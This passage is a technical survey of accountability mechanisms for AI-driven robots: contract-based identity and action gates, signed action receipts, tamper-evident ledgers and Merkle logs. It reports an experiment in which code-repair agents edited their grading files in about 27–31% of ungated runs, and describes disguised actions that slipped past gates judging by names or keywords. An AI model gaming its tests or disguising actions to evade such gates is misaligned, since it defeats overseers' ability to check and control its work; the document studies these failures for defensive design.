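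### When an update changes the measurement

Each software update changes the measurement that the verifier should expect. For ordinary updates, the robot's maker can sign a list of approved measurements with their dates, and the verifier can reject old versions with known faults. Someone investigating an accident then needs the list as it stood that day.

A robot that learns at work is much harder to attest. If 100 robots each adjust their model's weights every night, they produce 36,500 new measurements a year. Nobody could review that many models, and a signature on an unreviewed model would mean little.

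Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, argue that the robot's identity should therefore not depend on its weights. They propose a fixed contract, S, that states what the robot is for, what it may never do, which abilities and bodies it may have, and who may update it. Its identity is the hash of that contract:

H = h(S)

H stays the same however much the robot learns. If the robot needs wider authority, the operator must sign an update to the contract, which produces a new hash. The robot may reduce its own authority without a signature.

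A gate between the model and its tools enforces the contract. It judges each action by its effects and ignores the name the model gives it. If A(π) is the most that a proposed action π could do, and L is the limit in the contract, the gate allows the action only if

A(π) ⊑ L

The symbol ⊑ means "uses no more authority than". Suppose the warehouse robot's contract limits it to 1 metre per second. It may learn a smoother route around the pallets on its own. If it learns a manoeuvre that needs 1.5 metres per second, the gate blocks it until the operator signs a new contract.

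In a companion paper, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, prove a bound on the chance that any action exceeds the limit:

Pr[violation] ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash

The three terms are the chances that the gate underestimates an action's effects, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone breaks the cryptography. The bound does not depend on how badly the robot has learned. The proof assumes that the learning software can't modify the contract or the gate.

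This moves the difficulty into δ_A. For a robot, the gate would have to predict physical effects, including those of combined actions. Lifting a heavy load and turning sharply may each be safe alone but could together tip the robot over. The theory requires the gate to account for every such interaction. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no general method can do this for arbitrary programs, and recommend restricting the robot to a limited set of well-defined actions.

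### How the researchers tested the fixed contract

The main experiments used code-repair agents running on two small language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers kept telling the agents that their code was still failing. Without the gate, the agents tried to edit the files used to grade them in 27% of runs with Mistral and 31% with Qwen, including all 12 runs on each model's worst task. With the gate, no such edits went through. Qin and colleagues describe this zero as a consequence of the design, not an estimate of how often the gate would fail.

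They therefore attacked the gate separately with 32 disguised actions, such as reaching a forbidden file through a misleading link. The share that got through depended on how the gate identified each action's effects.

| What the gate examined | Forbidden actions allowed |
|---|---|
| The action's name or stated purpose | 75% |
| Suspicious words in the action | 50% |
| The file path, before execution | 25% |
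| The file actually opened during execution | 0% |

The last result is encouraging, but the same team designed both the attacks and the gate. Even if the 32 attacks had been a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

Some of the other tests had a robot choose among physical actions in a scenario, but no robot carried them out. Qin and colleagues state that their experimental claims don't cover physical execution. Their research system, AEROS, implements the proposed updates and other changes over a robot's life, but they know of no experiment that has followed one robot through all of them.

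They also tried to identify a model from its behaviour, which could reveal that a cloud provider had replaced the model without changing its name. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 test questions. A longer test might distinguish them, but a replacement that gave the same answers to every question would still pass. This is a good reason to use hardware attestation for the model, even if the robot's identity depends on a contract.

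An intruder could publish the correct H while running a different gate, so a TPM or TEE has to attest the gate's code along with the contract. H does not identify the weights that chose a particular command, so an investigator would want the robot to log a hash of its current weights as well, even though nobody approved them in advance.

The operator's signing key is the other weak point. An operator could widen the robot's authority and then restore the old contract after an accident, which would also restore the old hash. Qin and colleagues propose recording every change in a public append-only log. The log can guard against this only if it shows the date of each change and the operator cannot rewrite it.

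## Signed receipts from the agent's side and from the robot's controller

A log that the operator cannot rewrite is only as useful as its entries. Proposed formats for AI agents' signed receipts contain similar fields but differ in who holds the signing key, which may be the company that runs the agent or the party that receives the agent's command.

### A receipt for the drive to aisle 7

The table shows what a receipt for the warehouse errand could contain. Its fields come from several formats, and no single format includes them all.

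| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Drive to aisle 7, no faster than 1 metre per second |
| Inputs | Hashes of the worker's request, the camera image and the robot's position |
| Policy decision | Allowed, with the hash of the policy in force |
| Authorising person | The shift supervisor's identifier, with a signature from the supervisor's own key |
| Software identity | Hashes of the agent program and the model's weights, with a recent quote |
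| Time | 6 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Previous receipt | The hash of receipt 211 |
| Signature | Made with the key of the program that wrote the receipt |

Hashing the inputs keeps the receipt small and keeps pictures of the warehouse out of it. Somebody still has to store the originals, because a lost image can't be recovered from the hash used to verify it.

Before signing, the program has to put the fields into a fixed form. A file that lists the speed before the turning rate means the same as one that lists them the other way round, but the two have different hashes. The usual remedy is a published rule that sorts the field names and removes optional spaces. If C is that rule, then

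signature = Sign( C( all the other fields ) )

previous(n + 1) = H( C( receipt n, with its signature ) )

If the operator's program signs the receipt, most of the fields are still a self-report. Two entries in the table, the supervisor's signature and the quote, can be stronger evidence because they come from the supervisor's key and a hardware key, respectively. If the operator only types the supervisor's name, the receipt is much weaker evidence, although it would pass the same signature check.

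### Two drafts for receipts signed on the agent's side

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) is the more widely implemented of two current proposals. It is designed mainly for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools. A small program sits between the agent and its tools, compares each call with a policy, and signs the decision. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes a similar record that can also go into a transparency log. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in such logs.

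| Field | Farley | Toraman |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Name of the tool | Name of the operation, with a risk class the issuer chooses |
| Inputs | Optional hash | Required hash of the parameters |
| Decision | Allow, deny, rate-limit or require approval | One of seven verdicts, including ALLOWED, EXECUTED and FAILED |
| Authorising person | Optional evidence, which may carry its own signature | Optional name and time, which nobody authenticates |
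| Software identity | Optional trust level of the agent | Identifier of the agent, with an optional model name |
| Policy | Optional hash of the policy files | Optional hash of the policy |
| Previous receipt | Optional hash | Required hash, except in the first receipt |

Neither draft is a standard. Farley's is at its fourth version (numbered 03), dated 29 August 2026, and expires on 2 March 2027. It is an independent submission for information only. Toraman's second version (numbered 01) is dated 15 August 2026 and expires on 16 February 2027. Toraman intends it for the IETF's standards track, but the IETF's tracker lists it as an individual document that no part of the organisation has adopted. A third proposal, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), has the agent's operator issue the records and an independent custodian keep the log. It expires on 15 October 2026.

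The signing rules are still changing. Farley's April version gave two conflicting instructions, one to sign the sorted text directly and the other to sign its hash. The August version forbids hashing the text before signing it. An investigator who applies the wrong rule will reject a genuine receipt, so the operator should record which version its software followed.

The August version lists eleven implementations, but eight of them come from Farley's own projects, ScopeBlind and Veritas Acta. The other three belong to Microsoft, AWS and Sigstore, and none of those signs receipts. Microsoft's toolkit reads them, the AWS software evaluates policies, and Sigstore's Rekor is a public log that can store receipts. None of the eleven implementations controls a robot. The April version mentions a sensor for refrigerated goods that issues receipts for temperature, movement, light and location. Farley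 presents it as evidence that the format works outside software, but gives no test results.

### What a valid receipt can leave out

An investigator may learn very little about the errand from a receipt that satisfies Farley's draft. The only required fields in a decision receipt are its type, the time, the issuer, the tool's name, the decision and the signature. A valid receipt could therefore show that a call to the "drive" tool was allowed without giving the destination or speed. To protect privacy, Farley forbids putting raw prompts or tool arguments in the receipt, so the speed can be covered only by the optional hash. For an investigator to establish the speed, the robot's operator would have to make that hash compulsory and give a copy of each original command to someone who would not benefit from losing it.

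Hashing a short command may not keep it secret. Suppose the warehouse has 50 possible destinations and the robot accepts speeds up to 1 metre per second in steps of 0.01. A competitor with the receipts could hash all 5,000 combinations in a moment and see which one matches. Toraman therefore allows a hash that also takes a secret key. This prevents the competitor from guessing the command, but an investigator also needs the operator's key to check it. If the operator destroys the key, nobody can check its old hashes, and the draft has no rule against this.

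The policy hash is easier to check. Farley's August version specifies how to compute it. The operator hashes each policy file separately, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. Hashing the joined files would be ambiguous, because files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same result as files containing "a" and "bc". If the operator publishes the files, anyone can confirm that the policy behind a receipt set the limit at 1 metre per second and not at 5. An accident investigator needs the version of the policy that was in force when the accident happened.

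Both drafts are weakest at recording who authorised an action. Toraman's format labels the authority behind an action as HUMAN, SERVICE, POLICY or SANDBOX_SIM, but HUMAN does not identify the person. A separate approval field can hold a name and a time, but the operator fills in both, and the approval time may be later than the receipt time.

Farley's evidence field can hold a separate signature, for example from the supervisor. An investigator should count it as independent only after getting the supervisor's public key from outside the receipt and confirming that the operator does not control that key. The supervisor signs the kind of evidence, its state, a reference and perhaps a time, but nothing from the receipt. The same signed claim of "authorization: satisfied" could therefore go into one receipt for aisle 7 and another for aisle 12. To prevent this, the reference should be a hash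 of the particular errand.

Neither draft measures the agent's software. A model name in Toraman's optional field is just text that the operator supplies. Output binding, which Sokolov tested with an emulated TPM, could fill this gap by tying the receipt to an attestation quote.

### Allowed, attempted and done

Farley warns that a receipt for an allowed action does not show that the action took place. After the policy check, the network might fail or the navigator might reject the goal. A system that needs proof of execution has to issue another receipt that links the decision to the result once the tool returns.

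In Toraman's draft, the verdict EXECUTED records only that the agent's side sent or attempted the action. In July 2026, reviewers on the SCITT mailing list pointed out that the first version's phrase "real-world outcome" mixed up three claims, and Toraman separated them in August. For the warehouse errand, the three claims are that the supervisor approved this drive beforehand, that the controller reported arrival, and that the robot physically reached aisle 7. If the wheels slip, the first two can be true and the third false. The basic receipt establishes none of the three, and the draft leaves the formats for evidence of them to other documents.

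Robots also spend much of their development in simulation, so a verifier needs to know whether a receipt describes a real drive. Toraman's format has three fields that can mark an action as simulated, and a verifier must reject a receipt if these fields contradict each other in certain ways. But if an operator consistently marks a real drive as simulated, the receipt is still valid. Only outside evidence, such as the controller's own record, could reveal the false marking.

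### The missing last receipt

Each receipt contains the hash of the one before, so an operator cannot remove receipt 150 without breaking the link from receipt 151, but can remove the last receipt without breaking any link. If the collision happened during the action in receipt 212, the operator can hand over receipts 1 to 211, and every signature and link will be correct. Farley points out that the most recent receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide, which is almost certainly true after an accident.

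The remedy is for the operator to regularly sign a statement of how many receipts exist and the hash of the latest one. If the insurer holds a statement that there were 212 receipts at 09:15, it can tell that a set of 211 is incomplete. Each statement has to go to the insurer, or to a shared ledger with outside witnesses, before the operator has a reason to change it. Farley does not specify where it should go.

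A statement every minute would still leave up to a minute of receipts exposed. A statement sent at the start of each of the robot's errands would help more than one sent on a fixed schedule, because the investigator would at least know that an errand had begun.

### The receiving service signs

All the receipts described so far come from the agent's side, where the operator controls the signing key or the program that uses it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the agent's request should sign instead. When an agent orders a spare part, for example, the supplier's server would sign a receipt for the order. The operator does not have the supplier's key, so it cannot later alter that receipt.

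Figuera's Sello protocol distinguishes the agent's owner, on whose behalf the agent acts, from the operator that runs the agent. The agent carries an authorisation token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs the token, so the agent cannot substitute a different key.

1. The agent sends its request and the token to the service.
2. The service checks the token's signature and either carries out the request or refuses it.
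3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. It submits the receipt to a public log.
6. The owner later finds the receipts through a hash of the token, checks them and decrypts them.

In symbols,

receipt = Sign( service's private key, Encrypt( owner's public key, body ) )

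Encryption lets the service publish the receipt without revealing what the agent did. Other people can still see which service signed it and which receipts belong to the same token.

The protocol assumes that an attacker may control the agent, the operator's computers and the network path between them. Such an attacker can rewrite the operator's logs but cannot forge a receipt from an honest service. If the operator's log shows an order for one part and the supplier's receipt shows ten, the owner has evidence that the log is wrong. This improves on the agent-side formats, where the same attacker could change both the log and the receipt.

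Sello also accounts for stolen service keys. A thief could write a receipt today and date it before the theft, so Sello ignores the date in the receipt and checks whether the key was still valid when the public log accepted the entry.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds none that combines signing by the receiver, encryption to the owner, a public log and retrieval by the owner. The comparison is the inventor's own and may slightly underrate Signet, an open-source project. Figuera's text describes a version of Signet in which the tool server signs responses with its own key, but the comparison table doesn't credit Signet with receiver-side signing. Signing by the receiver therefore predates Sello, although the full combination may be new.

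### Sello's tests and limits

Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop, with a stand-in for the public log running in the same program. Over ten runs of 1,000 receipts, making a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each signed receipt occupied 467 bytes. The cryptography takes little time, but the tests did not include a network, an attack or an agent doing a task. The argument for Sello's security is based on reasoning about its design.

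An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, so its owner can't tell it apart from an agent that did nothing. A dishonest service can collude with the operator to sign a false receipt. A log can omit some of the receipts that match a search, even if those it returns pass every check. An owner who loses the decryption key loses access to all past receipts.

After an accident, investigators may need to read receipts encrypted to the owner's key, but the owner may be a suspect and could claim to have lost the key. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator's key, but has not built this. An insurer's key could serve the same purpose.

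Adoption is the most immediate limit. Figuera says that no services use Sello in 2026 and sees no present reason for one to start. A robot maker has an easier task because it can build receipts into every controller it sells, without persuading thousands of separate websites.

### The robot's controller as the receiver

Figuera does not discuss robots, but the idea applies to them too. The robot's controller receives the commands, so it would sign the receipts. Each receipt would contain the exact command, a counter, the time, whether the controller accepted the command, and the wheel readings that followed.

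The two sides know different things about the errand, as the five questions from the start of the investigation show.

| Question | Receipt from the agent's side | Receipt from the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action? | The request and any approval the agent received | Only what arrived with the command |
| Were the sensor data true? | The hash of the image the model received, true or not | The wheel readings, true or not |
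| Which software chose the command? | The agent's name, or a quote | Which key signed the command |
| Did the controller receive that command? | Only that the agent sent something | The command as it arrived |
| What did the robot then do? | What other programs reported back | What the wheel sensors reported |

An investigator would want both receipts, and linking them takes some work. The agent sends one tool call, while the controller receives 600 velocity commands, so the hashes of the two will never match. To link the receipts, the navigator could attach the hash of the agent's receipt to every velocity command. ROS 2's basic velocity message contains only speeds and turning rates, so the engineer would need a different message type. Farley's optional reference for linking receipts from different systems covers only the agent, the type of action, the permissions and the time, so a drive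 at 0.8 metres per second and one at 1.5 could have the same reference.

The navigator sits between the two signers, so even with a proper link, a compromised navigator could attach the hash for aisle 7 to commands that send the robot to aisle 12. The controller's receipts would accurately record the robot's turns but wrongly link them to the supervisor's errand. Attesting the navigator, or recording its path through the program, is therefore still useful when both ends sign.

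Sello's rule for removing duplicates would also fail on a robot. It treats receipts as one event if they have the same signer, token, action type, input, output and time, rounded to the second. A robot driving in a straight line may receive twenty identical velocity commands in a second, and the rule could merge them into one. Including the counter in the comparison would solve this.

By a rough estimate from the laptop timings, a receipt for each of the 600 velocity commands would take about 0.27 seconds of processor time over the thirty-second drive and 280 kilobytes of storage. A receipt for each of the 15,000 control cycles would take about 6.8 seconds and 7 megabytes. The slow cases are more of a problem than the average. In Figuera's tests, one receipt in a hundred took longer than about 1.5 milliseconds, or 3.1 milliseconds in the worst run. A control cycle lasts only 2 milliseconds,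 and most robot controllers are slower than an M2. The controller should therefore sign in a separate task that cannot delay the motors, or sign one receipt for a batch of commands.

The order of events also needs to change. A Sello service acts first and signs afterwards, so if the robot hits a rack and the impact destroys the controller, the most important receipt may never exist. A controller could instead sign that it has accepted the command before it moves, send that receipt off the robot, and sign the result later.

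### Whose key is in the controller

Sello works because the service is independent of the operator. A supplier's server usually belongs to another company, but a robot's controller may belong to the company that runs the agent. That company could then extract or misuse the controller's key to sign any receipt it liked, so the receipts would not be independent evidence even though they come from the receiving side.

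Receipts from both sides are most useful when the two signers have opposite interests. Suppose an outside firm runs the agent and the warehouse owns the robot. After a collision, the firm wants to show that it sent a safe command, and the warehouse wants to show that the robot received a dangerous one. If both receipts give a speed limit of 1 metre per second, the investigator can rely on that figure, because if it were false, one party would have signed it against its own interest. If the firm's receipt gives 1 and the warehouse's gives 1.5, either a program in between changed the value or one party is lying, though the receipts can't show which.

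Where one company owns everything, the robot's manufacturer could install the controller's key in a secure chip and certify it. The owner would then have to physically attack the chip to copy the key. An owner with full control of the controller's software could still have the chip sign a false receipt, so the manufacturer would also have to restrict which software may use the key.

### Every route to the motors

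These receipts don't help if a command can reach the motors without producing one. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every request pass through the check. On the warehouse robot, the check might be a signing program beside the agent. If the controller also accepts unsigned commands, an intruder can bypass the signing program and publish a velocity command directly. The robot will move, but the chain of receipts will remain intact because the command was never added to it.

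The direct velocity channel is only the most obvious route. A technician may have a handheld remote control, and the controller may have a maintenance port that accepts test movements. An update to the controller's software can change how it treats every later command. Someone with a screwdriver can bypass the controller by connecting to the wires between it and the motor drives. SROS 2 can restrict who writes to a ROS 2 channel, but it has no effect on the maintenance port or the wires.

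The engineer therefore has to list the routes and decide how to handle each one. The controller can reject unsigned velocity commands. The handheld remote can have its own key, so that its commands also produce receipts and an investigator can tell them from the agent's. The manufacturer can disable the maintenance port whenever the robot is outside a workshop. The wires are the hardest to protect, because the motor drives would need to check who is sending the signal, and simple drives can't.

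An emergency stop should not depend on a signature, because a lost key or a full disk would then prevent the robot from stopping. The controller can accept an unsigned stop command and sign a receipt for it afterwards. This exception is safe for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, as long as the command can only stop the robot. A drone would fall if it stopped, so it needs a different safe action, such as landing.

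The controller can also look for signs of a route that the engineer missed. If its accepted commands account for 8 metres of travel and the wheels turned far enough for 12, either the wheels slipped or something else moved the robot. This comparison needs no new hardware on a robot that already has wheel sensors, and it could detect someone driving the motors through the wires, unless that person also disconnected the sensors.

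### HDP-P: a guard before the actuator

*HDP-P* is a proposal from the company Helixar AI, written specifically for robots. It belongs to the Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) family of protocols, which record what a person has allowed an agent to do. It is available as a small Python package, version 0.1.1. A guard program checks each proposed action before it goes to an actuator, the part that produces movement, such as a motor or gripper.

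The guard's main input is a signed token from whoever delegated the task. The token specifies the type of robot and its work area, the permitted actions, the forbidden zones, and the maximum force and speed. It also has entries for a hash of the model's weights and for whether someone validated the model in simulation. It can limit the agent's ability to pass its authority to other robots. In the package's example, a robot arm may pick, place and move objects with a force of up to 45 newtons and a speed of up to 0.5 metres per second.

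The token also sets a ceiling on how irreversible an action may be.

| Class | Meaning | Helixar's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reversible | Reading a sensor |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Picking up an object and putting it down |
| 2 | Normally irreversible | Gluing parts or pressing them together |
| 3 | Irreversible and harmful | Crushing something, overriding safety limits |

The guard checks that the token is valid, the action's class does not exceed the ceiling, the token does not prohibit a class 3 action, the target is outside the forbidden zones, and force and speed are within the limits. A token can also require a person's confirmation for class 2. These checks go further than ROSClaw's speed limits because they connect each action to a particular delegation of authority.

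The irreversibility classes fit an arm at a workbench better than a robot among people, because the class depends on the surroundings as well as on the command. Driving to aisle 7 would normally be class 1, since the robot can drive back, but it could be class 3 if someone has stepped into the aisle. The action in the package's example contains only a description, a force and a speed, and the documentation does not explain how the guard works out the class from these. If it relies on the description, a hijacked agent could describe a harmful action in harmless words. Most of Qin and colleagues' disguised actions got past a gate that judged actions by their descriptions.

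Helixar says the guard's first check stops an unsigned command from a language model that has fallen for malicious instructions, but this is true only of a program without a token. In the example, the signature covers the token but not the action, which is a separate piece of data. A hijacked agent that already held a valid token would therefore still pass the first check. The other limits would then have to contain it, and they might allow the robot to go to the wrong aisle at a permitted speed. Having the delegating person sign each errand would be stricter but would give that person more work.

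In the example, the guard returns "approved" or "blocked" to the program that called it, and that program decides whether to send the action to the robot. A faulty or hostile program could ignore the result or never call the guard. Complete mediation would require the guard to run inside the controller, or the controller to accept only commands that the guard had signed. The documentation doesn't describe either arrangement or a signed receipt of the guard's decision.

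Helixar links to an online demonstration with Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, and offers an adapter for LeRobot, a library for robot learning. The documentation reports no test results from a real robot or a simulation, so there are no published figures for how many dangerous commands the guard stops, how many safe ones it blocks by mistake, or how long it takes.

### Could any action go undetected?

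Some researchers hope to detect every wrong action, even those they can't prevent. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), Gupta proposes adding audit agents, which continuously compare what an agent intended with what it did. As Figuera describes the method, the audit agent looks for differences between the first agent's plans and its outputs. A guarantee that every action would be detected would be valuable for robots, because an investigator could treat the absence of a record as proof that nothing had happened.

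Such a guarantee depends on complete mediation, meaning that every command to the motors passes through a point the auditors can see. Suppose the warehouse robot has four routes to its motors and the auditors can see all of them except the maintenance port. An intruder who uses that port leaves the agent's plans and outputs unchanged. The plans and outputs still match, and no evidence of the intrusion reaches the auditors, so even a perfect audit agent would find nothing wrong.

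Covering all four routes is necessary, but the audit agent also has to be genuine, keep running and judge correctly, and the operator must not be able to remove the last receipt.

Figuera proposes two additions, neither of which exists yet. The first is to compare the agent's own log with the receipts from the services it called. If the robot controller's receipts showed a movement with no matching entry in the agent's log, that would point to another source of commands. The second is a heartbeat, a signed message that certain services would send at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. A controller could send one every second with its latest counter value. Missing heartbeats would then indicate a problem but not its cause, and an intruder who controls the network can block heartbeats as easily as receipts. Heartbeats would also be more useful for investigating an incident than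 for protecting a person in the aisle, because at 0.8 metres per second the robot travels 80 centimetres between two of them.

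## Robot logs on shared ledgers

Sello and the receipt formats depend on a log that the operator cannot rewrite. Robotics researchers were building such logs before language models began to operate robots. *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) proposed a flight recorder for ROS 2 that publishes hashes of a robot's log on a blockchain. The recorder was meant to prevent a manufacturer or intruder from shortening or altering the log after an accident.

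### What the Black Block Recorder publishes

The recorder is an add-on for rosbag2, the ROS 2 program that saves a robot's messages to a database. For each message, it computes

h(i) = HMAC( h(i−1), message i )

The starting value h(0) is random, so two logs that begin with the same messages don't produce the same hashes. The key at each step is just the previous result, which may already be public. Anyone with the log can therefore recompute the chain, unlike the log by Abela and colleagues, which uses secret one-time keys. The protection comes from sending checkpoints to the ledger:

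checkpoint = ( i, h(i) )

A checkpoint takes 36 bytes, 32 for the hash and 4 for the number. The messages are stored off the ledger, on the robot or elsewhere. The ledger also lists the names and types of the recorded channels, so a reader could learn that the warehouse robot has a camera but not what it filmed.

The ledger runs on Hyperledger Sawtooth, blockchain software that can restrict which computers may join. These computers, called validators, run a program called a smart contract. It accepts a checkpoint only if the checkpoint comes from the recorder registered for that log, has a higher number than the last one, and is signed with both the robot's key and the recorder's key. Someone who steals both keys can add false checkpoints but can't change the ones already on the ledger, as long as most of the validators are honest.

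The checkpoints also make a missing last receipt detectable. If the robot publishes checkpoint 18,000 just after a collision, the operator can't delete the last 500 messages unnoticed.

White and colleagues estimated the bandwidth needed to publish checkpoints, using a TurtleBot3 that recorded about 1,000 messages and 1.4 megabytes a second across 20 channels. Publishing a checkpoint for every message would take about 400 kilobits a second. Publishing one per channel per second would take about 110 kilobits a second, or 1% of the rate at which the robot wrote to disk. Each checkpoint covers all earlier messages in its channel, so publishing fewer checkpoints only makes an edit harder to locate. The ledger would grow by less than a kilobyte a second.

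The speed tests ran on a laptop-class Intel processor, not on a robot. The recorder's processor load and rate of lost messages were close to those of the standard rosbag2 software. The design also puts the recorder in a TEE, but the paper gives no timings for running it there.

To save space, the ledger can keep only the first hash and the most recent checkpoints. This is risky for accident investigations because the validators never see the messages, so a dishonest recorder could continue from a rewritten log and wait for the ledger to discard the old checkpoints. Somebody should therefore keep the ledger's full history for as long as a claim is possible.

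### When commands travel through the ledger

Later researchers put the robot's data on the ledger itself. Salimi, Peña Queralta and Westerlund used Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain for companies that know one another's identities, in *Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain and ROS 2 Integration for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2022). A ground robot and a drone searched a room with shelves, and the ledger recorded the objects they found and, every five seconds, each robot's position. The blockchain added little work for the robots' computers, partly because it ran on another machine.

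Fabric groups entries into blocks and doesn't confirm an entry until its block closes, which happens when the block is full or a time limit expires. The team sent Fabric over 200 messages a second and measured how many it could process.

| Block closes after | Entries per second |
|---|---|
| 5 messages or 5 seconds | 183 |
| 20 messages or 5 seconds | 69 |
| 100 messages or 5 seconds | 29 |
| 100 messages or 0.1 seconds | 70 |
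| 100 messages or 0.025 seconds | 155 |

At 183 entries a second, the ledger could record every velocity command from nine warehouse robots, at 20 commands a second each, but not all of the 1,000 messages a second from the single TurtleBot3 in the Black Block Recorder's example.

A year later, the same laboratory also sent the commands through the ledger. Fu, Salimi and colleagues (2023), in *Event-driven Fabric Blockchain*, connected two ROS 2 networks through Fabric, with a drone on one and its controller on the other. The drone's position went through the ledger to the controller, and the velocity command came back the same way. The ledger therefore recorded every remote command that reached the drone. Programs on the drone's own network could still command it directly.

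The average round-trip delay was 0.55 seconds at both 70 and 110 messages a second. The paper also gives a one-way delay of 0.35 to 0.4 seconds, which would make the round trip at least 0.7 seconds, so these figures are approximate. An older version of the software, which repeatedly checked the ledger for new entries, failed above 100 messages a second. The new version is notified of each entry instead, and it handled more than 250 messages a second in a simulation with three drones.

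Real Tello drones, which are small and inexpensive, could follow a path at 0.5 metres per second through this connection. At higher speeds, the controller failed because the drone had moved too far by the time each command arrived. The warehouse robot, moving at 0.8 metres per second, would travel 44 centimetres during a delay of 0.55 seconds. Fu and colleagues suggest predicting where the robot will be when the command arrives, but they did not test this. They also used automatic scripts instead of human operators and did not try to tamper with the record.

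Later results on robots seem to be scarce. *Immutable & Explainable Black Box Recorder*, a GitHub repository by the user laurafbec, contains ROS 2 code that stores records on a blockchain and uses a language model to explain the robot's behaviour. The repository lists no releases. An investigator would still have to check the model's explanations against the log, because the blockchain protects only the records.

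### Recording first and publishing later

A robot can avoid the ledger's delay by acting on a command before the ledger has confirmed the record.

1. The controller accepts a command, numbers it and moves the robot.
2. A separate program adds the command to a local log and updates the hash.
3. Once a second, this program sends the latest hash to the ledger.
4. The ledger confirms the hash while the robot continues driving.

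Batching sends one hash to the ledger for many commands. This prevents a slow ledger from delaying the motors, but it leaves the newest commands unprotected for longer. With a checkpoint every second and 0.4 seconds for confirmation, up to 1.4 seconds of driving would have no confirmed checkpoint. That is 28 velocity commands, or 1.1 metres of travel at 0.8 metres per second.

Those may be the commands that caused the collision. The program could also publish a checkpoint as soon as a bump sensor triggers, because any hash in the Black Block Recorder can serve as a checkpoint at any time. The computer and its network connection would still have to keep working after the impact.

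Kyostra's *Verifiable Physical Execution for Robots*, a funding proposal on the forum of the blockchain project 0G, also keeps the ledger out of the control loop. Kyostra's program would run on the microcontrollers that drive the motors. It would sign a record whenever it limited a command or responded to a fault, then publish hashes of these records in batches. An investigator could then see, for example, that the agent had requested 1.5 metres per second and the motor controller had reduced it to 1. Kyostra is still seeking funding to build the signing system and make its first use of 0G, and the proposal contains no results.

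OpenMind's FABRIC (unrelated to Hyperledger Fabric) is a network for robots to identify themselves and coordinate. It is also best treated as a plan for logging robot commands, because no published test appears to have used it to record them.

### Proving one entry out of 10,000

Checking one message in a hash chain against a later checkpoint means repeating every step in between, so the investigator also needs all the messages in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left:

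leaf = H( 0 ‖ entry )

parent = H( 1 ‖ left ‖ right )

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from presenting a parent node as a log entry. Suppose a log has eight entries and entry 3 is the command to drive to aisle 7. The operator gives the investigator that entry and three hashes.

1. The investigator hashes entry 3.
2. She combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
3. She combines that with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
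4. She combines that with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8, and compares the result with a root that somebody outside the company saved.

The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. If the operator had changed the speed in entry 3, the result would not match the saved root. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384, a log of 10,000 entries needs up to 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The investigator doesn't have to see the other 9,999 entries, which may concern other customers.

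A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since someone last saw its root. If an insurer saved the root when the log had four entries and the log now has eight, then

root of 8 = H( 1 ‖ root of 4 ‖ hash of entries 5 to 8 )

The operator supplies the last hash, and the insurer does the calculation. If anyone has changed or removed one of the first four entries, the insurer's old root will no longer match the log. Checking logs of other lengths requires a few more hashes.

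White and colleagues knew about these trees but chose a chain because adding a message to it takes the same small amount of computation however long the log is. This suits a robot with a small computer and leaves the extra work to the auditor, who has a bigger one.

### Right to History: a Merkle log for an agent's actions

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their computers. Zhang's program, PunkGo, checks each action against the agent's permissions and a budget, then records it in a Merkle tree. It can also hold an action until a person approves it, and it records both the approval request and the person's answer. Zhang built PunkGo for personal computers and did not test it with a robot.

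On a fast desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record an observation and about 1.3 milliseconds to record an action that changed something. It recorded between 390 and 450 actions a second. When Zhang edited the third of five entries directly in the database, the proof for that entry failed. A separate verification program accepted all the proofs for a log of ten entries.

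These speeds would suit an agent's tool calls but would be too slow for 500 control cycles a second, and they would probably fall as the log grew. At 1.3 milliseconds per action, PunkGo should be able to record over 750 actions a second. The measured rate is lower, probably because the program loads every earlier hash each time it adds an entry. Producing a proof took 1.4 milliseconds with 1,000 entries and 19 milliseconds with 10,000, and a test with 100,000 proved impractical. The warehouse robot would pass 10,000 entries on its seventeenth errand if it logged all 600 velocity commands on each one. Zhang expects that loading only the necessary hashes would fix the slowdown.

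PunkGo does not log rejected actions by default, though Zhang mentions this as an optional extension. ROSClaw does log them, which is more useful after an accident. If a hijacked agent tried nine forbidden destinations before finding one that the rules allowed, PunkGo's default log would show only the tenth attempt.

The agent also carries out each action itself and then reports the result. PunkGo checks the report's format, but not whether the report is true. Zhang compares this to the public logs of website certificates, which record the certificates an authority has issued but do not check their contents.

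### NovaFabric and the missing witness

Someone with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo, edit its database and build a new tree. Zhang excludes this attacker and leaves both TEEs and outside copies of the root to future work.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a more developed system with the same weakness. The system is an open-source recorder that saves each run of an AI agent as a set of files, which it can sign and add to a Merkle log. It also has a ledger meant to anchor these records, but the October 2026 version writes its only anchor to the same machine. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that this proves the records are internally consistent, but not that anyone independent witnessed them.

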